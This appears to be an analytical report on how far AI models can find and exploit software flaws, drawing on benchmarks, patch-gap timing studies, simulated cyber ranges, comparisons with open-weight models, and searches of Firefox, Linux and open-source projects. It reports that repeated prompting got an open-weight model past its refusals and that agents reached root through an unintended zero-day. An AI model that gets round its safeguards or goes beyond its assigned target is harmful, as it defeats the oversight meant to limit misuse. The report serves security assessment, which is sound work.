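Results are weaker for web applications, where there is often no crash to confirm a flaw. Dahiya and colleagues built five applications, including a shop and a bank, with 118 known flaws. The agents could use the applications but not read their code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 17 of the flaws when told only to test the application at a given address. (This is 14%, but the paper's summary gives a range of 4% to 8%.) It found 36 with tools for controlling a browser and inspecting web traffic, and 83 when it also had a detailed procedure for each kind of flaw.

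Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the same procedures, found 48 real flaws and reported 45 false ones. Its precision, the share of reported findings that were real, was 52%, so about half of a maintainer's checks would be on flaws that don't exist.

Dahiya and colleagues designed both the applications and the procedures, which may have made the procedures look better than they would on other applications. But the improvement fits Cloudflare's experience that many narrow tasks work better than one broad search.

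The models in that study are also no longer the strongest. ETV Bharat reports that on a newer web benchmark, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the known flaws and Astra found 32%. The benchmarks differ, so these figures do not measure progress since the earlier study, but they show that even a recent model trained for this work can miss more than half of the known flaws.

Some low scores reflect refusals. In Dahiya and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 refused in two or three out of five runs. On RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra refused all of them, even with the extra access OpenAI gives to approved defenders. Outside researchers who can use only the ordinary version of a model therefore measure its safeguards along with its skill, and may underestimate what someone could do after bypassing them.

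### Real products without a known flaw

A benchmark built from known flaws can't measure how well a model would do on a target with no known flaws. The security company Irregular addresses this with FrontierCyber, which *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes as using ordinary commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws and no prepared route to an exploit. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 in tests that Irregular ran with OpenAI.

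This is better evidence of Astra's improvement than its perfect score on ExploitBench, because success depends less on remembering published flaws. But the challenges have no planted flaws, so some of the 140 that Astra did not solve may have no solution, and we cannot tell from its 38% score what share of the possible attacks it missed.

An exploit that works in a benchmark may also fail in a real attack. Lee and Brumley tested each exploit on one fixed version of V8. A real attacker may not know which version the target runs, may get only one attempt, and may have to avoid security software that looks for suspicious behaviour. Neither ExploitBench nor ExploitGym includes defenders who could notice the attack and respond.

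## Experiments that imitate an attacker

ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw. A real attacker also has to do so before users install the fix, and then usually has to move through the rest of the network. Researchers have tested these abilities by timing models on recent patches and by having them attack simulated networks, called cyber ranges.

### Timing the patch gap

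Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public source code before it releases the version that contains them. Until that release, anyone can study the fixes, but ordinary users can't install them. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic measured how quickly models could turn such fixes into working exploits (*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, 2026).

Xiao and colleagues chose 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine that shipped in February and March 2026. For each fix, a model received the changed code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. They removed the test that Mozilla's developers had written for the flaw, because it could have shown the model how to trigger it. The model had no internet access and could use up to three million tokens per attempt.

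A crash counted only if the model's input crashed the old copy and not the new one, which showed that the model had found the right flaw. To prove a full exploit, the model had to read a random secret from a file that the engine normally blocks access to.

The Windows test was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code. The model received the compiled programs from before and after each patch, a partial reconstruction of the code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's short public notice. It then worked on a live Windows machine as a user with few privileges, and succeeded if it gained full control of the machine. All 21 flaws were in the kernel and became public after the tested models' training data ended.

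| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes tested | 18 | 21 |
| Mythos Preview: flaws triggered | 14 | 18 |
| Mythos Preview: working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8: flaws triggered | 11 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8: working exploits | 2 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview's first crash | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Mythos Preview's last exploit | About 12 hours | About 5.7 hours |
| Time the update takes | Median of 19 days from public fix to release | 7 days until 90% of managed devices are offered it, and a forced restart on day 11 |

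The 5.7-hour figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), and the Windows update times are for Autopatch, a Microsoft service that Xiao and colleagues consider faster than most. Each time for Mythos Preview is the fastest of three attempts at a flaw. An attacker who worked on the flaws in turn, rather than all at once, would need longer, but the gap between hours and days is so wide that this hardly matters. Mozilla has since started releasing its small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, which is still slower than the slowest exploit.

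Mythos Preview was also more consistent than the other models. When Xiao and colleagues gave it 50 attempts at each Firefox flaw, it triggered seven of the flaws on every attempt. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

The Windows crashes cost about $2,200 in total to produce, and the exploits cost $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person without special expertise can now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. Their results don't fully support this, because Mythos Preview exploited 8 of the 21 Windows flaws, the total cost was well above a few thousand dollars, and the model was not available to the public. But an attacker doesn't need an exploit for every patch, and $2,000 is a low price for a working one.

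The exploits ran only in the JavaScript engine, as in Anthropic's earlier Firefox test. The researchers had also identified the security fixes in advance, whereas an attacker who watches Mozilla's code has to recognise them among all the other changes. The Windows flaws only help someone who can already run programs on the machine, so they would come later in an attack.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Organisations that use these ratings to decide which patches can wait may therefore be relying on an estimate of which flaws human experts would bother to exploit.

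Exploits used to take much longer. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit after disclosure. The change is harder to see in real attacks, since Lbath and colleagues found no clear drop in the time between disclosure and recorded attacks in 2026.

### The same race with an open-weight model

Anthropic could withhold Mythos Preview from the public, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, because anyone can download its parameters. The Chinese company Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. *Open-weight models*, a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI of its work on these models, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000.

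According to Lbath and colleagues, Epoch limited the model to information that was public at each release. The resulting exploits were "one-click", meaning the victim has to do one thing, such as open a link. This is closer to a real attack than running code in an isolated JavaScript engine, but the attacker still has to get the victim to click and may need another flaw to escape the browser's sandbox.

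Calculating a success rate would require the number of releases and fixes on which the model failed, as well as its six successes. But a single working exploit for a current release is enough to endanger people who use that release. The experiment therefore shows that restricting Mythos Preview no longer keeps this particular ability from attackers.

### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses cyber ranges to see whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes one range, The Last Ones, which imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.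 Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

| Model | Date | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | No |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 attempts | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* gives the first result and the model's average of 22 completed steps. The GPT-5.5 figures are from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) quotes AISI's post on the newer version, which was the first model to complete both ranges.

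Ten attempts per model are too few to rank models of similar ability. A difference between two and three successes is almost no evidence that one model is better. On The Last Ones, the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times and the older version three times. If the two were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of those nine successes by chance almost one time in five. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

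Because the steps come in sequence, small gains in reliability at each step also make a model finish much more often. Suppose every step had the same chance of success and any failure ended the attempt. A model that succeeded at each step about 96% of the time would finish all 32 steps in 30% of attempts, and one that succeeded about 98% of the time would finish in 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty, and models tend to stall at particular ones. AISI points out that a model could stall because it lacks the hacking skill for that step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

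### What the ranges leave out

Like ExploitBench and ExploitGym, AISI's ranges have no active defenders. They also have no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. In a real company, a failed attempt might alert someone who then cuts off the attacker's access. A model that finishes the range in three out of ten independent attempts has an 83% chance of finishing at least once in five attempts. If the first failure ends the attacker's access, the chance stays at 30%.

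An attacker who is caught can also lose more than the attempt. Defenders may find and repair the flaw the attacker used, reset the stolen accounts, and warn other organisations. A test that starts each attempt with a fresh copy of the network includes none of these losses. An attacker who wants to avoid them would have to move more slowly and carefully than a model in a range needs to, and the published completion rates don't measure how well a model would do when working that way.

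The ranges also give the model a target. Experts built The Last Ones with a route through it, and the model starts inside. A real attacker has to choose an organisation, find out what software it runs and get in, and may then find no way further. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment did not measure the time needed to find targets, deliver an exploit and avoid detection. But a criminal can often choose among thousands of organisations and attack the weakest, so failure in one well-defended network would not show that a model is harmless.

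### Measuring skill by the length of a task

AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert 20 hours. Estimating expert time for each task lets researchers put very different tasks on one scale and see how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it still succeeds a set share of the time, often half. If the horizon grows from one hour to two in six months, the doubling time is six months.

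In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described performance in some areas as doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. Lyptus Research tested offensive cyber skills with 291 tasks. The Decoder reports that it found the time horizon, or the length of task that models can complete, had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024, which is more than fourfold a year. The horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026.

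These figures depend heavily on how many tokens the researchers let a model use. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. Lyptus takes this as a sign that its estimates are too low. The difference also means that a horizon is hard to interpret without the token limit, and that a patient attacker can get more out of an existing model by letting it use more tokens.

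The measure also doesn't account for defenders. An expert may need 20 hours for an attack on an unmonitored simulated network and several weeks for the same attack on a monitored network.

### How soon open-weight models follow

A developer's monitoring and access limits stop working once people can run a model on their own computers, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse. Safeguards had little effect in AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated attempts.

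AISI therefore measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, using its ranges and 70 short tasks, such as analysing an unfamiliar program or breaking a cipher. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. On The Last Ones, one of the ranges, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and stalled after about step 11. These results put the lag at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

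The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), that the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, an earlier closed model from February.

Neither result showed whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos Preview, which in April had brought one of the largest jumps in capability AISI had seen. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 appeared in August, four months after Anthropic's partners first received Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 ranked behind only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models compared.

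Anthropic then ran its own comparison on a benchmark of browser-engine flaws, which Lbath and colleagues cite. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview had as many attempts, the difference is about eight exploits, which could easily be chance. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open ones, but it had little to gain from reporting that a rival's free model nearly matches its own restricted one. CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 to be only about four months behind the US frontier.

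Other estimates are longer:

| Estimate | Open-weight models | Basis | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's own set of tests | About 4 |
| CAISI, September 2026, cited by Lbath and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | CAISI's assessment of its cyber capabilities | About 4 |
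| Lyptus, reported by The Decoder | Models up to early 2026 | Length of cyber tasks | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | An index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Record-setting models since 2024 | Twelve security benchmarks | About 8 |
| Lbath and colleagues | First documented use | Finding and validating flaws in real software | About 10 to 14 |

### Why the estimates differ

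The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Lbath and colleagues took every open or closed model that set a new record on one of twelve benchmarks since 2024, fitted a line to each group's scores over time, and measured how far apart the lines were. They found a lag of about eight months, with a range of 5.4 to 10. This is an average over more than two years, so if the lag has narrowed recently, as AISI's figures suggest, the method will be slow to show it.

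How far ahead or behind a model appears also depends on the tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks and almost seven months behind on its ranges, perhaps because a long attack also requires planning. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. Epoch AI's index, by contrast, mostly measures exploit building. Its first version combined about fifteen benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend.

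That makes the disagreement over GLM-5.3 harder to explain, because Anthropic's comparison also measured exploit building. If Epoch counts back from GLM-5.3's release in August, its estimate puts the model level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic's test puts it almost level with Mythos Preview. The results may differ because GLM-5.3 is unusually good at browser flaws, which would also fit its six Firefox exploits, and weaker on the other benchmarks in Epoch's index. In that case a single number for the lag would be misleading, because attackers will use an open-weight model for whatever it does best.

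It is also unclear whether open-weight models lag further behind closed models in hacking than in other abilities. CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of a closed model from December 2025, a lag of six months, which is longer than its lag in cyber. Epoch's figures suggest the opposite, with a general lag of about four months in May 2026 and a cyber lag of six to seven months in October.

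The estimates of 10 to 14 months measure a different interval, from the first documented case of a system finding and validating real flaws without human help to the first documented case of an open-weight model doing the same. The interval is 10 months if most of the reported flaws have to be real, and 14 months if the results have to be as accurate as an expert's. Somebody has to build a harness for a new model, use it, and publish the outcome, a step an attacker would skip, so Lbath and colleagues regard these figures as upper limits.

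Most testers also compare models under conditions that an ordinary attacker doesn't have. When CAISI tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, it switched off the safeguards of the American closed models to measure their full capability. The public versions keep their safeguards, so an attacker who can't bypass them may find a recent open-weight model more useful than a closed model that scores higher.

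Open-weight models' lower prices can narrow the lag further. AISI estimates that a full attempt at The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. Extra attempts help only with tasks that the weaker model sometimes completes, and V4-Pro did worse on the range than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models. On tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost 28 cents on average and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so its results probably slightly understate what they can do.

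AISI describes the lag of four to eight months between the best closed models and downloadable models with similar skills as preparation time for defenders who have access to the closed models. But organisations can need half a year or more to install a patch widely, so some would still be fixing flaws that a restricted model found in its first weeks when a comparable downloadable model came out.

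## Searches of real software

Members of Project Glasswing used their early access to Mythos Preview to search their own products for flaws. AI companies have also searched widely used software that belongs to others. Nobody knows how many flaws such software contains, so nobody can measure what share a model missed. People can check what share of the flaws it reports are real, but the result depends on who checks, because a company assessing its own model has a reason to be generous and a maintainer who must repair each flaw has a reason to be strict.

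| Search | Software | What people did | Findings | Who confirmed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, from 2024 | Mostly open-source projects | Prepared targets or helped when needed, at least at first | 87 reports by October 2026 | Maintainers, who fixed 82 |
| XBOW, to June 2025 | Web applications with bug bounties | Left the agent to work alone | 1,060 reports | The bounty programmes, for 886 reports |
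| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Firefox | Worked with Mozilla on the reports | 22 vulnerabilities | Mozilla |
| Glasswing partners, to May 2026 | Their own products | Ran the searches | More than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity | The partners, to an unknown extent |
| Anthropic with Mythos Preview, to May 2026 | Over 1,000 open-source projects | Checked some of the findings | 23,019 suspected flaws | Mainly six security firms, for 1,752 findings |
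| Mozilla with Mythos Preview | Firefox 150 | Ran the search and fixed the flaws | 271 vulnerabilities | Mozilla |
| GPT-6 Cyber, autumn 2026 | Firefox | Used the model to search and propose patches | 81 high-severity vulnerabilities | Mozilla |
| GPT-6 Cyber, October 2026 | Linux kernel | Built the harness and reviewed results before reporting them | 1,724 reproduced flaws | Mostly OpenAI |

### Big Sleep and XBOW

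Google's Project Zero and Google DeepMind built Big Sleep, an agent that looks for unknown flaws in software. In 2024 it found a memory-safety flaw in SQLite, a database engine inside most phones and browsers. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it appeared in an official release, so ordinary users never ran the flawed code.

In 2025 Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw, which Google said attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. Google's threat analysts had seen signs of the planned attack, which made the search easier than one with no leads. The developers fixed the flaw before the attack could go ahead. If Google's account of the attackers' plans is right, this is a rare case of a search leading to a fix for a flaw that attackers were known to have.

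Maintainers had fixed the flaws described in 82 of Big Sleep's 87 reports by the end of October 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues. Maintainers rarely repair a flaw that doesn't exist, so probably at least 94% of the reports were real.

XBOW, a security company whose agent tests web applications, sent far more reports. By June 2025 it had sent 1,060 to bug bounty programmes on the platform HackerOne. The programmes had closed 886 of them and judged 72% of those, or about 638, to be genuine. Depending on how the other 174 were judged, between 60% and 77% of all XBOW's reports would be genuine. The companies judging them had no reason to be lenient, since they pay for valid reports. A genuine report can still duplicate one that someone else sent first.

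### What the Glasswing figures show

Anthropic's first update on Project Glasswing, published in May 2026, covers two separate searches. About 50 partners examined their own software, while Anthropic used Mythos Preview to examine more than 1,000 open-source projects. Only the open-source search comes with detailed figures on precision:

| Step | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 | |
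| Suspected flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 | 27% of all findings |
| High- or critical-rated findings that people assessed | 1,752 | 28% of those the model rated high or critical |
| Assessed findings that were real | 1,587 | 90.6% of those assessed |
| Real flaws that the assessors also rated high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those assessed |

Six independent security firms did most of the assessments, and Anthropic did a few. The assessors rejected 165 findings and judged another 493, nearly a third of the real flaws, to be less serious than the model had estimated. Anyone deciding which flaws to repair first would therefore need to check the model's severity ratings as well as whether each flaw exists.

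Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and concluded that the search was on track to have found nearly 3,900 flaws of high or critical severity. If the 1,752 findings were a random sample, this would be a good estimate, with a margin of error of about two percentage points, or a range of roughly 3,750 to 4,000 flaws.

But Anthropic does not say how it chose which findings to assess. If it began with those that looked most convincing, a smaller share of the remaining 4,450 would probably prove to be high or critical. If that share were 40%, the total would be about 2,900. If the assessors began with the doubtful cases, the total could be above 3,900. With no assumption about the rest, the total could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544.

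The 90.6% rate also doesn't apply to the 16,817 findings that the model rated medium or low, because the sample included none of them. The evidence therefore doesn't support multiplying all 23,019 findings by that rate to get almost 21,000 real flaws. The sample also can't be used to estimate how often the model underrates a flaw. If 5% of the medium and low findings were actually high or critical, there would be about 840 more serious flaws.

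People may already have known about some of the 1,587 real flaws, because Anthropic confirms that a flaw exists before it checks whether the maintainers already have a fix.

One new and serious flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit that let an attacker forge the digital certificates that browsers and apps rely on to recognise a website. A forged certificate could have made a fake bank website look genuine.

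The partners reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month, or about 200 each on average. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these flaws people had checked, so the precision of the open-source search can't be assumed to apply to them. Partners know their own code better than outsiders, which might make their checking more accurate, but they may also have counted findings before checking them. Cloudflare, one of the partners, counted 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the false-alarm rate better than human testers', but the update doesn't give either rate.

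Anthropic withheld most details of the flaws because many were still unfixed. This protected users, but it also kept outsiders from checking much of the 10,000 figure.

### Firefox after several searches

Several AI models searched Firefox for vulnerabilities in 2026, and the results give some evidence on whether repeated searches run out of flaws to find. In February, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Anthropic reports that Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. That is almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla fixed in Firefox in all of 2025.

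Mozilla engineers Brian Grinstead and Christian Holler said most AI-generated bug reports were garbage but these were different (InfoQ, 2026). Each included a small test case, a detailed proof and a suggested patch, so Mozilla could check it quickly.

Mozilla later tested Mythos Preview on its own code and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Anthropic points out that this was more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found. The update does not compare the effort behind the two searches, so part of the increase may come from a longer search or from Mozilla's knowledge of the code. Still, Mozilla's fixes confirm the findings much better than a laboratory's own estimate would.

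GPT-6 Cyber then found another 81 flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that the model also showed that 30 known problems were more serious than Mozilla had thought. In a statement quoted by Help Net Security, Grinstead said the model found these flaws after several generations of leading models had helped Mozilla harden the browser.

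The 81 flaws suggest that one thorough search with a strong model can still miss many of a program's serious flaws. They don't show that further searches will keep finding more indefinitely, because GPT-6 Cyber may have searched more extensively than earlier models or found flaws in new code. A better test would give successive models the same version of Firefox and the same budget.

### The Linux kernel search

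OpenAI's largest published search covered the Linux kernel, which runs servers, supercomputers and Android phones. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), OpenAI's researchers ran the search in mid-October to find flaws that would let someone with an ordinary account gain root access, which is full control of the machine.

Agents first picked out security-relevant parts of the kernel that an ordinary user can reach, which came to roughly three million of its more than 40 million lines, or about 7%. A second group of agents searched those lines and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. A third group tried to trigger each one in an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724 in 30 hours.

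Further agents tried to exploit the most promising flaws on machines with a normal desktop version of Linux and its standard protections. The results include several counts that are easy to confuse:

| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 2,308 | Suspected flaws |
| 1,724 | Flaws that agents reproduced |
| 1,169 | Working exploits that gained root access |
| 948 | Different flaws behind those exploits |
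| 588 | Different exploited flaws that were previously unknown |
| 304 | Serious flaws that OpenAI had reported to the maintainers with suggested patches |

The figure of 588 comes from Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, and the figure of 304 reports comes from Clubic. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* gives 1,726 reproduced flaws instead of 1,724. The 1,724 figure is probably right, because it matches the 74.7% success rate that Help Net Security reports.

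A working exploit is stronger evidence than a model's written report, because it is clear whether the agent gained root access. People still had to check which flaw the agent had used. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but 20 of those gained root access through a different zero-day from the one being tested. An attacker could still use those 20, but including them would distort a count of which flaws are exploitable. OpenAI then added a separate check that each exploit used the intended flaw. Its researchers also review every exploit, patch and severity rating before they send a report.

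The number of previously unknown flaws may also indicate how often different people find the same ones. By the time OpenAI finished its ten-day search and analysis, developers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws and another 299 were under public discussion. That leaves 588, exactly the number of previously unknown flaws, so OpenAI may have counted a flaw as unknown only if nobody else had raised it by then.

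If so, other people already knew about 38% of the flaws that OpenAI's agents had exploited. That is far above RAND's yearly estimate of 5.7% for privately held zero-days, but the two figures measure different things. Fuzzers may have reported some of the 360 known flaws long before, without anyone acting on the reports. In that case, the model's main contribution was to show that these flaws were dangerous.

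The search cost $1,213,430 in computing charges, or about $1,280 for each flaw the agents exploited. Mythos Preview's exploits for patched Windows flaws cost roughly $2,000 each. The Linux figure also includes the cost of finding the flaws, but the comparison is rough because the targets differ and neither figure includes people's time.

OpenAI's researchers studied 166 exploits closely and found ten techniques that were new to them and to outside kernel experts they consulted. Clubic reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws with the same research tool. One of these accounts may have confused two figures, so the apparent improvement from 166 to 948 needs better confirmation.

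### Flaws in other products

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber also found two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, that an attacker could combine to escape its sandbox. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the flaws before the company reported them to Google.

In tests that Irregular ran, Astra found a memory flaw in a widely used open-source database and built an exploit that ran code on the database server. Irregular reproduced the flaw in several versions, including the latest. The industrial security company Dragos put one of OpenAI's models in a simulated power plant and gave it very little information. According to Dragos, the model found two zero-days in engineering software that handles data from protective relays, the devices that cut power when they detect a fault.

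These cases show that the models can find serious flaws in several kinds of software, but not how often they succeed, because OpenAI and its partners chose which cases to describe. Irregular and Dragos provide some outside confirmation, though both worked with OpenAI on the tests.

### A common scale for the evidence

The searches differ in how much people helped, how many findings were real and who confirmed them. Lbath and colleagues, led by researchers at NIST, the US government's standards institute, tried to rate such results on common scales. They adapted the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, which depend on how much of the driving a person still has to do.

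| Scale | Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A0 | The system contributes nothing |
| | A1 | It advises a person who does all the work |
| | A2 | It carries out specific steps that a person sets |
| | A3 | It plans and runs the whole task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| | A4 | It completes the task on a given target without help |
| | A5 | It also chooses its own targets and works across many of them for long periods |
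| Correctness | C0 | Most results are wrong |
| | C1 | Most results are right |
| | C2 | Results are right as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time if nobody has published an expert rate |
| | C3 | Results reach the C2 standard in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years |
| Evidence | E1 | The organisation that built the system reports the result |
| | E2 | The report includes details that others can check |
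| | E3 | An independent party has confirmed the result |

Lbath and colleagues assign a system an autonomy level only if most of its results are correct. Having a person check the findings afterwards does not lower the level, because that is how the researchers measure correctness. They separately grade finding flaws, validating them, writing patches and checking patches.

On these scales, early agents such as Big Sleep reached A3 in 2024, and XBOW reached A4 with C1 correctness in June 2025. In August 2025, an agentic system for Android apps reached A4 with expert correctness, after confirming 97% of the zero-days it reported. Agents could therefore find and validate real flaws without help well before Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026.

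Mythos Preview achieved the same accuracy on code that experts had already examined for years. Its grade of C3 is based mainly on the security firms' assessment of 1,752 findings. Patching reached A4 in October 2025, four months after discovery did, but Lbath and colleagues found less evidence about patching.

Both publicly available and open-weight systems later reached A4 with expert correctness in finding and validating flaws. The evidence for public systems is a test in which a security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of the commercial agent Aikido Attack. For open-weight models, it is the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, in which 94.5% of the reports from DeepSeek V4 Pro proved true. That study covered only one product, so the open-weight result is much less certain than the claim that unattended discovery began in 2025.

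### How the survey gathered its evidence

Lbath and colleagues built a collection of 53,057 sources and used AI agents to search and read it. The agents graded each combination of task and type of access twice. They had to support each grade with a quotation, and a program checked that the quotation appeared in the source. One agent then argued for higher grades and another for lower ones, and a third judged their proposals.

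Two of the survey's authors also scored the 16 most recent combinations and agreed with the agents on the autonomy level of only ten. After they clarified the rules and the agents scored everything again, they agreed on the highest level for 15 of the 16 and on 90% of the individual steps they kept. This later agreement is less independent, because the two authors had changed the rules after seeing where they disagreed and were reviewing the agents' answers.

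The survey is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Its main scoring and review agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and the systems they assessed include Anthropic's own. Checking quotations prevents invented ones but can't catch a misleading choice of evidence. The authors' review reduces this risk, particularly because they checked every step against its sources.

The date for unattended discovery doesn't depend heavily on laboratories' own claims. When Lbath and colleagues removed results without checkable details, the date moved from June to August 2025, which is still eight months before Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's partners.

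A larger problem is that their correctness scale measures only precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. Precision matters to maintainers, who have to spend time on every report, but it doesn't measure how many flaws a system can find or how dangerous they are. A cautious system that reports ten obvious flaws could score higher than one that finds a thousand serious flaws along with some false alarms. Companies may also publish only their best results.

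### What sceptics doubted

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher at the AI Now Institute, and Bruce Schneier expressed doubts about the laboratories' claims. One reason for doubt is that a count of suspected flaws means little without the number of false alarms. The six security firms partly addressed this by confirming 90.6% of the findings they assessed, but that rate may not hold for the findings they did not assess, and it does not measure the precision of the partners' 10,000.

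Laboratories sell the models they describe, so a dramatic announcement is also advertising. Mozilla's fixes are good evidence that the results are more than marketing, because Mozilla decided for itself which flaws were real and serious. OpenAI's Linux figures still depend more on OpenAI's own checks. On the survey's scale, the 81 Firefox flaws come close to E3. The 948 exploited Linux flaws fall short of E3 until outsiders have confirmed more of them.

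Sceptics can also point out that AI models were finding flaws before the restricted models. The survey supports this, and so do the small models that recognised some of Anthropic's showcased flaws with help. But the newest models may still add more than a little, since Mythos Preview was the only model that built complete exploits in the main runs of ExploitBench.

Daniel Stenberg based his doubts on his own software, cURL, in which Mythos Preview found one vulnerability, of low severity. Anthropic's open-source search produced an average of up to 23 suspected flaws per project, including minor ones and false alarms. The cURL result is a reason not to assume that every project contains many serious flaws, but one project can't show what the model would find elsewhere.

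Stenberg had good reason to distrust AI-generated reports. In 2025 only about 5% of the reports that cURL received were valid, compared with 97% at wolfSSL in a later count. By October 2026 he was describing a large volume of high-quality reports, which suggests that AI reports had improved greatly. But he still saw mostly low- and medium-severity flaws. The later evidence weakens his objection that AI reports are mostly worthless, but for cURL it supports his doubt that they reveal many serious vulnerabilities.

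## What happened to the reports

Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of the security reports cURL received in the first half of 2025 were AI slop, and few of the rest were valid. In November 2026 Anthropic sent the project 45 reports in a single email. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 of them identified real problems in the code, but the maintainers considered only five of these vulnerabilities. AI reports had become far more accurate but still created a lot of work for a small team.

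### cURL's year

cURL ended its bug bounty in January 2026. It also moved its security reports from the platform HackerOne to GitHub, decided this was a mistake, and moved them back on 1 March, still without rewards, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*.

The number of reports kept rising after the rewards ended. In a May post that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg said cURL was getting more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024, and that their quality was "way higher than ever before". By October he thought invented reports had been practically gone since the spring. Ending the rewards may have helped, because people had less reason to submit whatever a model produced. But better models are probably the main cause, since good reports multiplied even without rewards.

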